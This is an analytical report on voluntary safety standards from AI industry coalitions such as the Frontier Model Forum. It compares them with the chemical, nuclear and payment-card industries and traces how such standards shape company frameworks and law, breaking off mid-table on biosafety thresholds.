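# Voluntary safety standards set by AI industry coalitions, and their effect on companies' own rules and on law

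## What coalition standards are and how they could change a company's rules

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often agree on shared safety practices, including how to test a model before release, which dangers to test for, and what to publish about the results. Some of these agreements come from industry bodies and some from talks with a government. No law requires the companies to keep them, so how much the agreements matter depends mostly on whether companies change their own written rules because of them and whether they later become legal duties.

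A coalition standard is a written set of safety practices that several companies agree on and that no law requires them to follow. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on how to govern AI models once they are in use, groups four things as industry self-regulation: the Frontier Model Forum (a non-profit funded by leading AI developers), the safety policies of individual companies, the commitments that companies gave the White House in 2023, and voluntary use of a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Only the Forum's guidance and the White House commitments fit the definition of a coalition standard. An individual company sets its safety policy alone, and the NIST framework comes from a government agency and is adopted by companies individually.

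### Who writes the standard

Companies write some coalition standards on their own, such as the Frontier Model Forum's guidance. Civil society groups help draft others. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) mentions the Partnership on AI, in which technology companies and civil society groups work on guidance for the ethical development and use of AI. A brokered pledge is one whose text a government negotiates with the companies. The White House obtained one from 15 companies in 2023, and 16 companies gave another around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, by the Frontier Model Forum's count. A company that signs a pledge or code is called a signatory.

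A pledge brokered by a government is still voluntary. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists what a company can do under a voluntary measure without penalty: stay out, claim to take part but not follow the recommendations, follow only some of them, or follow them in a way that nobody outside can check. But the government may legislate if the pledge disappoints, and companies feel that pressure less directly when they draft a standard by themselves.

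### Internal rules

Internal rules are the policies a company writes for its own staff and models, whether or not it publishes them. Many are mundane. For instance, some of the software firms covered in *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025) forbid developers from putting source code into chatbot prompts.

For companies that build frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time), the internal rules that matter most here are in the safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does when a risk threshold is reached. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A typical clause, invented here as an example, might be: "If tests show that a model gives real help in making a biological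 weapon, we will not release it until the safeguards in Annex B are in place." The UK government's *Emerging Processes Frontier AI Safety* describes this approach in general terms. The company sets thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or release if the safeguards are missing.

Coalition standards are usually worded more loosely than that. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says that frameworks "should define clear capability or risk thresholds". A company could meet this standard with the invented clause above, or with a much weaker one. So even when a standard clearly prompted a company to write something down, how much of the content came from the standard is a separate question.

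Companies may also have rules they haven't published, so an outsider who sees a new document on a company's website often can't tell whether the company wrote a new rule or released an old one. *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how much AI companies had published of their rules for staff who report wrongdoing. OpenAI had published its full policy, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published only fragments, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published nothing.

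### Routes from a standard to internal rules

Companies do use outside documents in their own rules, at least in ordinary AI teams. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Earlier studies often noted a gap between a firm's stated principles and the daily work of its technical staff. More recent ones describe mandatory checklists, internal audits, and teams that adapt outside frameworks, such as NIST's, to their own processes. Most of these studies rely on interviews, so they are decent evidence of what staff do but weaker evidence of why the company adopted the rule.

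King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, which is about the chemical industry, describes three ways an association without formal penalties might still change its members' conduct: informal coercion such as shaming, the spread of new norms, and the copying of practices that work. For AI companies, it is useful to distinguish five routes that are more concrete than these, because each would leave different evidence.

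The most direct way a coalition can change a company's rules is to make a certain rule a condition of membership. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, requires applicants to publicly disclose guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of frontier models, according to its *Membership* page. If such a condition changes companies' rules, we should see some companies adopt the required rule shortly before they join. If every applicant had already had the rule for years, the condition only determined which companies could join.

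Shared drafting is harder to see from outside. The people who negotiate a coalition standard often also write or approve their own company's policy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board made up largely of member firms' heads of policy and public affairs. Someone who has spent a year negotiating the definition of a "threshold" will probably use that definition in the next revision of their company's framework. But companies' existing practices also shape the standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* draws heavily on the expertise of member firms, so matching wording may only mean that the coalition wrote down what one member was already doing.

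Public comparison works by embarrassing companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A coalition standard can give outside graders a common measure, and a company with a bad grade has a reason to add what it lacks. King and Lenox describe an opposite effect, a "smoke screen", in which companies look alike once they have all adopted the same code. Without the code, they would respond to public pressure in different ways, and those differences would help outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones.

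Customers and investors can also ask for a standard by name. Three of the firms in *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* had no chatbot standard to follow and relied on ISO 27001, an information security standard from the International Organization for Standardization, which required them to label their data by sensitivity. Deng and colleagues cite German practitioners who said client and business demands helped shape their rules on explaining a model's outputs. King and Lenox note that some socially responsible investment funds reward firms for adopting a trade association's code.

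Finally, companies may tighten their rules to prevent a law or to influence its content. There is reasonable evidence for this outside AI. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation and found that firms cut their toxic releases when the threat grew. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found in experiments that fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict environmental regulation among voters, activists and government officials. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A company that wants to prevent a law may therefore need to change its rules only a little, provided that its competitors do the same.

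### Two routes to legal force

Codification means turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty by writing it into a statute or regulation. This has begun for safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve companies' frameworks, observe that new legislation builds such frameworks into reporting requirements. A law can also codify a practice without copying its text. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, technical standards and codes of practice turn broad legal requirements into concrete obligations, and that industry has a large part in writing both.

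A standard can also acquire legal force without legislation, through courts, regulators and contracts. If a model injures someone and the victim sues for negligence, the court has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, and it may look to a widely accepted standard. Mueller and Yoo expect that a firm that followed such a standard could offer this as evidence of reasonable care, though the evidence would not settle the case. When a company advertises that it follows a standard, the US Federal Trade Commission can act if the statement is deceptive, and Mueller and Yoo suggest holding firms to account for false claims of this kind. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) also describes voluntary standards as common reference points for regulators and courts, though the organisation runs self-regulation schemes and so has some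 stake in this being true. A customer can write a standard into a purchase contract, which puts a supplier that ignores it in breach.

A legislature can strengthen this effect with a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from some liability if it follows a named standard. The standard stays optional, but a company that does not follow it loses the protection.

### Telling influence from coincidence

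Companies that join a safety coalition are often the ones that already took safety seriously. A difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined is a selection effect, and it can be mistaken for an effect of membership. In an invented example, ten companies belong to a coalition and ten do not, and the coalition's standard requires an outside team to test every new model before release.

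| Invented example | Had the rule before | Have it after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | +20 points |
| Non-members | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | +20 points |
| Gap | 40 points | 40 points | 0 |

The coalition's estimated effect is the members' change minus the non-members' change: (80 − 60) − (40 − 20) = 0. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Comparing only the 80% and 40% in the "after" column could suggest a 40-point effect, but the gap was already 40 points at the start.

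The zero depends on an assumption, namely that without the coalition the members would have risen by as much as the non-members did. There are several ways for this to fail:

- Non-members may have copied the published standard. Part of their 20-point rise is then the coalition's doing, and the estimate is too low.
- Members may have adopted the rule in order to get in. In that case some of the six "before" companies already reflect the coalition's influence.
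- Members had less room to rise. If no company dropped the rule, 2 of the 4 members without it adopted it, against 2 of the 8 non-members, which looks better for the coalition. With numbers this small, though, one company's decision moves the result by 10 points, and neither way of counting can carry much weight.

Real cases are messier still. Few companies build frontier models, and the ones outside a given coalition tend to differ from its members in size, country and business model, so a clean comparison group rarely exists. What remains is mostly detective work on dates and wording, plus whatever the people involved have said about their reasons. A rule that appears soon after the standard, uses its distinctive terms, and has no earlier version in the company's documents is fairly good evidence of influence. Timing alone is poor evidence, because other pressures arrive at the same moment.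 The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Four of the five had a seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board in its latest annual report and xAI did not, which fits the legal deadlines better than it fits membership. (xAI had signed the Seoul pledge, so this isn't conclusive about coalition standards in general.)

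Any apparent success needs two more checks. A company may adopt a rule on paper but make no effort to follow it, a risk that King and Lenox stress wherever outsiders cannot observe conduct. Companies can also loosen their rules later, which a count taken on a single date would miss. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that companies that once broadly prohibited military work were now working with armed forces.

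### The case for private standards, and the case against

Mueller and Yoo, legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that private standards are the best realistic way to govern AI. They concede that these standards have serious faults, but compare them with traditional government regulation as it works in practice, which also has faults.

Their first argument is that government agencies would struggle to hire enough experts. New AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 in the private sector, which few agencies could match. A handful of generalists would not be enough, because knowledge about medical AI is of limited use for self-driving cars.

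On speed, Mueller and Yoo recall that European officials spent over a year on a draft AI Act built around single-purpose systems, then had to overhaul it when ChatGPT appeared. They also criticise legal thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. The AI Act set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a vetoed California bill, SB 1047, set its at 10^26. A few months after the veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less compute. This example is weaker than it looks, because both texts had procedures for changing the number and analysts dispute how cheap DeepSeek's training was. Mueller and Yoo reply that those procedures are slow. Private bodies can also run into trouble by moving too fast. In the 1980s ISO planned a full architecture for computer networks in advance, with the backing of many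 governments, and lost to simpler internet protocols that engineers had tried out before approving them.

The remaining advantage is that a company can apply one standard to a product it sells everywhere, while a statute generally applies only within the jurisdiction that passed it. Mueller and Yoo admit that AI needs this uniformity less than the internet did, because an AI system can work well under different rules in different countries.

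The first objection is the risk of capture by incumbents. Large companies may steer a standard towards their own interests or use it to raise smaller rivals' costs. They can pay specialists to work full-time on standards, which most civil society groups can't. Mueller and Yoo answer that government has the same problem, citing a study in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups had. They add that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and application builders want different things and so check one another. They also propose better procedures. If civil society makes up 15% of a standards body, the other 85% can in principle declare a consensus over its objections, unless the rules require agreement within each group.

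These are decent answers for the bodies Mueller and Yoo mainly have in mind, which are open to anyone and decide by consensus. They apply poorly to a coalition of frontier developers, whose members are in the same kind of business and share many interests. When companies write the text alone, there is also no second group whose agreement the rules could require.

Critics also complain of vague wording. Mueller and Yoo largely agree about the many statements of AI principles, which they consider too abstract to guide anyone's work, but they reply that a proper standard turns a principle into measures that someone can verify. That is true of a testing protocol but much less true of a line about "clear" thresholds. Quite a lot of what AI coalitions have agreed on is closer to the line about thresholds.

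Companies can also free-ride, taking the good name that a coalition gives without doing what its standard asks. King and Lenox explain that if an association cannot keep bad performers out, they may join to disguise their record. *Beyond Training* describes a similar limit, that voluntary governance sets a minimum that binds only the signatories. Mueller and Yoo accept that some standards, such as those against biased decisions, cost money and bring a company no immediate return. They rely on three outside pressures to make companies comply: existing law on negligence and discrimination, public backlash against firms that choose the laxer of two standards, and above all the threat of new regulation, for which they cite the toxic-release findings of Maxwell and colleagues.

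The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues raise a problem for this last point. If a modest programme makes voters, activists and officials ask for less, adopting a weak standard removes much of the threat meant to produce a strong one. Mueller and Yoo's remedy is for government to keep monitoring the industry and keep the threat credible, so their case for private standards depends a good deal on a state that is willing and able to legislate.

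## Chemicals, nuclear power and payment cards: what older coalition standards achieved

Most coalition standards for frontier AI date from 2023 or later, so there has been little time to measure their effects. Companies in some older industries have followed shared voluntary standards for decades. Economists have studied the chemical industry's programme most closely, and nuclear power's has the best reputation. The payment card standard is a clear example of private rules that state legislatures made binding.

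### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the chemical industry's reputation suffered. King and Lenox cite polls in which the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for people who lived near a plant, the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful firm could not rescue its reputation alone. In October 1989 the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

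The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices, almost all of which specified actions rather than results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none when King and Lenox wrote in 2000. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

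King and Lenox tested the results using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which US plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

Firms in Responsible Care were larger and better known than other chemical firms, but they were also dirtier than others in the same line of business. This is the opposite of the selection effect that people usually suspect in AI, which is that the safer companies join. After 1990, members' relative emissions improved more slowly than non-members'. When King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model to remove lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That model estimates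 the programme's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. So the study is decent evidence against a large benefit and weaker evidence of harm.

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After Responsible Care began, the decline sped up only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates its benefits.

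The selection effect is a more basic problem. Firms may have joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, which would make the programme look worse than it is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has less left to do to meet the codes and is more likely to join. The same pressure has no direct effect on a Dow plant in Louisiana, so a difference in pollution between that plant and similar plants elsewhere is more likely to come from membership.

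Their published sample covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so members lost nearly four years of progress. The method relies on the fairly strong assumption that firms do not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another, for example from a Dow plant in New Jersey to one in Louisiana, although they ran statistical checks on it. The earlier version used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no average difference in most specifications and an increase of 7–9% in several others. The exact figure is therefore somewhat uncertain, but neither version found the average reduction that the pollution code was meant to produce.

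The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated that it prevented 0.66 per 100 plants. Both estimates come from the period when companies assessed themselves.

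A possible explanation is that a serious accident hurts every chemical company, as Bhopal did, while steady legal emissions attract much less notice. Barnett and King offer some support for this in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. They found that an accident at one firm did more harm to other firms after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. Members apparently shared a reputation worth protecting, and preventing accidents protects it more directly than cutting routine emissions does.

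### What outside audits added

Responsible Care later made certification by independent auditors mandatory, which allows a second test of the program. The association announced the requirement in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits, and they have to renew the certificate every three years.

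The overhaul came partly because government rules had come to cover most of the programme's original activities. The share rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% in 2002, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite. This suggests that legislators wrote the programme's codes into law, but they may have acted without taking anything from the codes, since Bhopal put pressure on governments too.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King names impartial evaluation as a feature of effective programmes, and cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions, though their 2013 draft had found a decline. *The effects of third party certification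 on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

Accidents are rare, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. But the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, and a company can run such a system well even if its goals are unambitious.

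Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that members did get a more tangible benefit, fewer planned inspections from the US workplace safety regulator, but the reduction was too small to lower their overall chance of an inspection. Planning fewer inspections for members would make sense if they were reliably safer. The accident studies partly support this for the years before certification, but the emissions studies give no reason to trust members in the same way on pollution.

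The American Chemistry Council still runs Responsible Care and presents it as a success. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) counts more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall in the most serious class of process safety events since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, it's hard to know how much of that fall is due to Responsible Care. Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026) reports that Canada's chemical association will make the American certification the only one open to its members.

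### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) traces INPO to the recommendation of a panel that President Jimmy Carter set up. INPO's representatives, however, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, at an early meeting that many in the industry had already seen the need in April and May of 1979. They also admitted that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation".

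The utilities had strong reasons to care about each other's plants, because a second accident could have turned the public against all of them and because they share the cost of a major accident at any one plant under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal nuclear liability law. According to an account of INPO in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files, utilities joined because of this shared risk. The account describes a form of peer review in which the utilities helped write INPO's performance objectives, committed to meeting them, and gave INPO the authority to press members for changes. Each utility remains responsible for the safety of its own plants.

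INPO's inspection teams include staff on loan from other utilities. INPO told the US Senate that its evaluations routinely cover how well a plant finds and corrects its own faults. After an inspection, INPO gives the plant a numerical grade, which it shares with the industry's chief executives but does not publish. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists the grades, confidentiality, a conference of chief executives and pressure from the industry among the reasons that the system works. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more willing to talk to inspectors, and a chief executive with a bad grade still has to face peers who could end up paying for an accident at that plant.

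Ellis's list also includes insurance rates, so a grade has some financial effect. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective than*, says that a US plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This is weak evidence, since Devanney is a blogger with a low opinion of the NRC. If the claim is right, though, plants have little practical choice about joining, even though membership is formally voluntary.

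The NRC gives INPO leverage over its members. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a member. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one of the two cases it ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignores INPO therefore risks a shutdown as well as embarrassment. This threat did not require a legislature to copy INPO's criteria into a statute, because the NRC already had the power to close a plant. The two bodies still work closely together, and jointly prepared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

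In the main scholarly account, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees credits self-regulation with much of the transformation in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. The case study is detailed and worth taking seriously, but its central claim is very hard to test because nearly every utility joined INPO at about the same time, leaving no group of similar non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general difficulty with programmes in concentrated industries. The accident also changed how the NRC regulated, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of self-regulation with those of the NRC's changes.

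Later assessments have mostly compared nuclear power with other industries. Wolak and Taylor compare it with finance, and credit INPO's monitoring and incentives with part of the nuclear industry's relative success in managing risk. Banks and reactors differ in so many other ways that this is closer to expert judgement than to a test of Rees's account. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

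INPO may find it harder to recruit newer companies. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that three developers of new reactors, Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy, have not committed to its programmes, though they said they might join. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

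### The payment card standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security requirements for businesses that handle card data. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks introduced it in 2004 to replace their separate programmes, when stolen card numbers were a growing cost for them and for banks. Shops and other merchants had to do most of the work, rather than the companies that agreed on the standard. A shop that wants to take cards signs a contract with a bank that obliges it to meet the standard, and the bank has its own obligations to the card networks.

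Under PCI DSS, large merchants generally undergo a yearly assessment, while small ones complete a questionnaire about their own practices. A merchant that fails can face financial penalties under its contract and, in the worst case, lose the ability to accept cards. Few shops could do without card payments, so the standard had considerable force before any legislature considered it.

In 2007, the Minnesota Legislature's *Access Devices; Breach of Security* made one of PCI DSS's central practices a legal duty, though it doesn't mention the standard. After a purchase has gone through, a business may not keep the card's security code, the number used to verify its PIN, or the full contents of its magnetic stripe. For debit purchases with a PIN, it may keep them for up to 48 hours. If a business breaks this rule and then suffers a breach, it must reimburse banks for costs such as replacing cards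 and refunding fraudulent purchases.

In 2009 Nevada adopted the entire standard, whereas Minnesota had used only part of a single subsection, according to InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009). Under the Nevada Legislature's *Security and Privacy of Personal Information*, a business that accepts payment cards "shall comply with the current version of" PCI DSS. Under a safe harbour in the same section, a business that complies owes no damages for a breach unless gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused it.

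The words "current version" mean that a private council can change what Nevada law requires by publishing a new edition. This keeps the law up to date without further votes, but InfoLawGroup's *Nevada's Security of Personal Information Law Post Four* (2009) called it one of the biggest problems with the statute, because businesses had to follow a constantly changing text. The statute also requires compliance by the date set by the standard or its council. Fox Rothschild's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard Comes to Nevada* (2009) objected that the standard had no such dates, because the card issuers set them independently. A legislature that adopts a private standard by reference can easily miss parts of the system, such as these deadlines, that exist only in contracts.

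Washington's law took effect in July 2010. According to Hunton's *Addition to Washington Breach Law Imposes Retailer Liability in Payment Card Breaches*, it lets banks recover the cost of reissuing cards after a breach from payment processors, vendors, and businesses that handle more than six million card transactions a year. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Certification of Enrollment* (2009), a company is not liable if the stolen data was encrypted or the company held a PCI DSS certificate.

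| | Minnesota (2007) | Nevada (2009) | Washington (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law name PCI DSS? | No | Yes, in its current version | Yes |
| Is meeting the whole standard a legal duty? | No | Yes, for businesses that accept cards | No |
| What does a business gain by complying with PCI DSS? | No stated protection | Protection from damages, with exceptions | Protection from banks' claims for reissued cards |

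The attorney general or a district attorney can also enforce Nevada's duty by seeking an injunction, and since 2021 a violation has counted as a deceptive trade practice. In a checklist for businesses, the Nevada Attorney General (2017) asks whether they comply with the current version of PCI DSS. Nevada has since applied the same drafting technique to its own government agencies, which must follow the current version of a private list of security controls, or the equivalent federal standards, as far as practicable.

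Most states did not pass similar laws. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* counts Minnesota as one of only three states whose laws let card issuers recover some of their costs after a breach. For a Nevada shop whose contract already required PCI DSS, the statute mostly added an enforcer and protection from lawsuits, because the contract would have required the shop to change its internal rules earlier. Putting a standard into law also does not show that it made card data safer.

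### A hypothesis for AI coalitions

The nuclear and card standards carried penalties that companies could not easily ignore. Responsible Care threatened only expulsion from a trade association, and for years that threat was empty. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why penalties matter. When self-regulation fails, the whole industry often bears the cost, so an individual firm has too little reason to spend money on self-regulation. A penalty shifts some of that cost back to the firm.

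King and Lenox suggested that industry self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". The later studies of certification give a reason to be more specific about the outsiders' job, because audits of management systems seem to have changed little. For AI, the hypothesis would be that a coalition standard changes what companies do, as opposed to what they publish, mainly under three conditions:

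- Someone outside the company checks results as well as procedures.
- Failure costs the company something it needs, such as insurance or access to customers.
- A regulator can step in when the coalition does not, as the NRC can with INPO's members and a federal agency can with those of FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator.

Where these three features are missing, we should expect members to produce new documents but behave much like non-members. This hypothesis rests on only three cases, and INPO had all three features, so we can't tell from its record which of them mattered. Responsible Care also counts against the hypothesis, because it apparently reduced accidents without outside audits or real sanctions. Perhaps a weak coalition can still help prevent disasters that would damage every member. If so, an AI coalition might do more to prevent a catastrophe at one company than to reduce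 harms that the public barely notices.

The legal outcomes suggest that precisely worded standards are easier to turn into law. Minnesota could turn a rule about deleting card data into a statute because it was clear when a business had broken it. Nevada could adopt PCI DSS whole because the text was detailed and a standing body maintained it. A legislature would have had much more trouble enacting "ongoing reduction", and would probably have similar trouble with AI standards that call for "clear" thresholds without defining them.

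Frontier AI shares one advantage with nuclear power: it has few enough companies that they can watch each other closely. But frontier AI developers lack the protection from competition that nuclear utilities had. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that regulation shielded those utilities from much economic competition, so a utility that spent more on safety had little fear of losing customers to one that spent less.

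## The Frontier Model Forum: conditions of membership and shared guidance

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. The Forum's guidance is the main example of a coalition standard that frontier developers write by themselves. The six members have given the Forum much less power than the nuclear utilities gave INPO.

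### Who runs it and who pays

The Frontier Model Forum is a trade association under US tax law, is funded by member fees and does not lobby. Each of the six companies has one seat on the board, which has no outside members, so the people overseeing the guidance are employed by the firms that would have to follow it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* gives the Forum's revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or $500,000 per member in 2025 if all six paid equally. The top salary that Mueller and Yoo cite for a new AI PhD is $800,000, so the 2025 revenue would pay for fewer than four people at that rate. An organisation this small could hardly test its members' models itself, so it depends on their staff for much of its technical knowledge.

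The AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million initiative, pays outside researchers. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors supported it from late 2023, and the Forum took over its management in 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, which company safety teams can run on their models. Shared tests like this may affect companies more directly than written guidance does, since a company that adopts one measures its models the same way its rivals do.

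The membership seems stable. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six companies in testimony to a House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). Five of the six gave supporting statements when the Forum released new guidance that November. Meta did not, though one missing statement is weak evidence for any conclusion.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that three of the Forum's founders also plan to launch a standards organisation of their own. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that the new organisation's remit would include standards for certifying outside auditors. The Forum does not certify anyone, so the plan suggests that these three companies see a gap in its work.

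### The conditions of membership

The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria cover capability, safety record and willingness to contribute. For capability, an applicant must give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely used for at least 12 months. A company therefore doesn't need the best current model, and firms outside the Forum, such as xAI, could probably meet the capability criterion.

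The safety record has three parts:

- The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating those risks. The criterion sets no minimum content. Guidelines without a single threshold, or any promise to hold back a model, could satisfy it.
- It must give evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, and that a review "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". A process that has never delayed anything would qualify, as long as it could. This evidence goes to the Forum, and the criteria do not require the company to publish it.
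- It must give evidence that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society. The criteria name no amount of money or number of studies.

Finally, members must take part in workshops and other activities and help to fund the Forum for at least three years. This is the only obligation that specifies a number. If the term runs from when a company joins, the founders could leave from July 2026, and Amazon and Meta can leave from May 2027.

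The criteria do not require members to follow the Forum's guidance, and they contain no procedure for checking members after admission or for expelling one. Even Responsible Care had an expulsion policy. There is no public record of the Forum disciplining any member, and it is unclear which rule it would use to do so.

There is no public evidence that any company changed its rules to join the Forum. Only Amazon and Meta could have done so, since the other four companies founded it. Both had already made public promises about safety by signing the White House commitments in July 2023, ten months before they joined. They published their safety frameworks only in February 2025, about nine months after joining, so the Forum must have admitted them on the basis of something less than a published framework. The Seoul pledge, which both companies also signed in May 2024, better explains when the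 frameworks appeared. One of them may plausibly have formalised an internal review process to show the Forum, but this is not documented.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that Forum members scored higher than other companies. The difference is likely at least partly a selection effect, because the Forum seeks applicants with "a proven commitment to AI safety", and such companies would score higher even if joining changed nothing.

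### Where the biosafety threshold came from

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief dated 12 May 2025, is the best of these for tracing influence because its appendix quotes all six members' thresholds side by side.

The May brief grew out of a working group that met every two months and included biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* lists common approaches to biological thresholds among the group's aims. An earlier brief from February, the Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), set out the available types of threshold. The May brief explains why companies mostly chose capability thresholds, which specify what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. Such thresholds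 track danger better than the amount of computing used in training does, and they are easier to measure than the probability of an attack.

A model reaches the shared threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. The Forum calls this help "non-expert uplift". Reaching the threshold should prompt further assessment or stronger safeguards, but the Forum does not treat it as proof that an attack is feasible, because an attacker would also need a laboratory and materials.

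All six companies already had something similar:

| Company | Version in force on 12 May 2025 | Whom the model would have to help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | People with basic scientific or technical backgrounds | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | An actor with few resources, towards a mass casualty event | Nothing specified |
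| Amazon | February 2025 | Someone who is not a subject expert | Other public research and tools |
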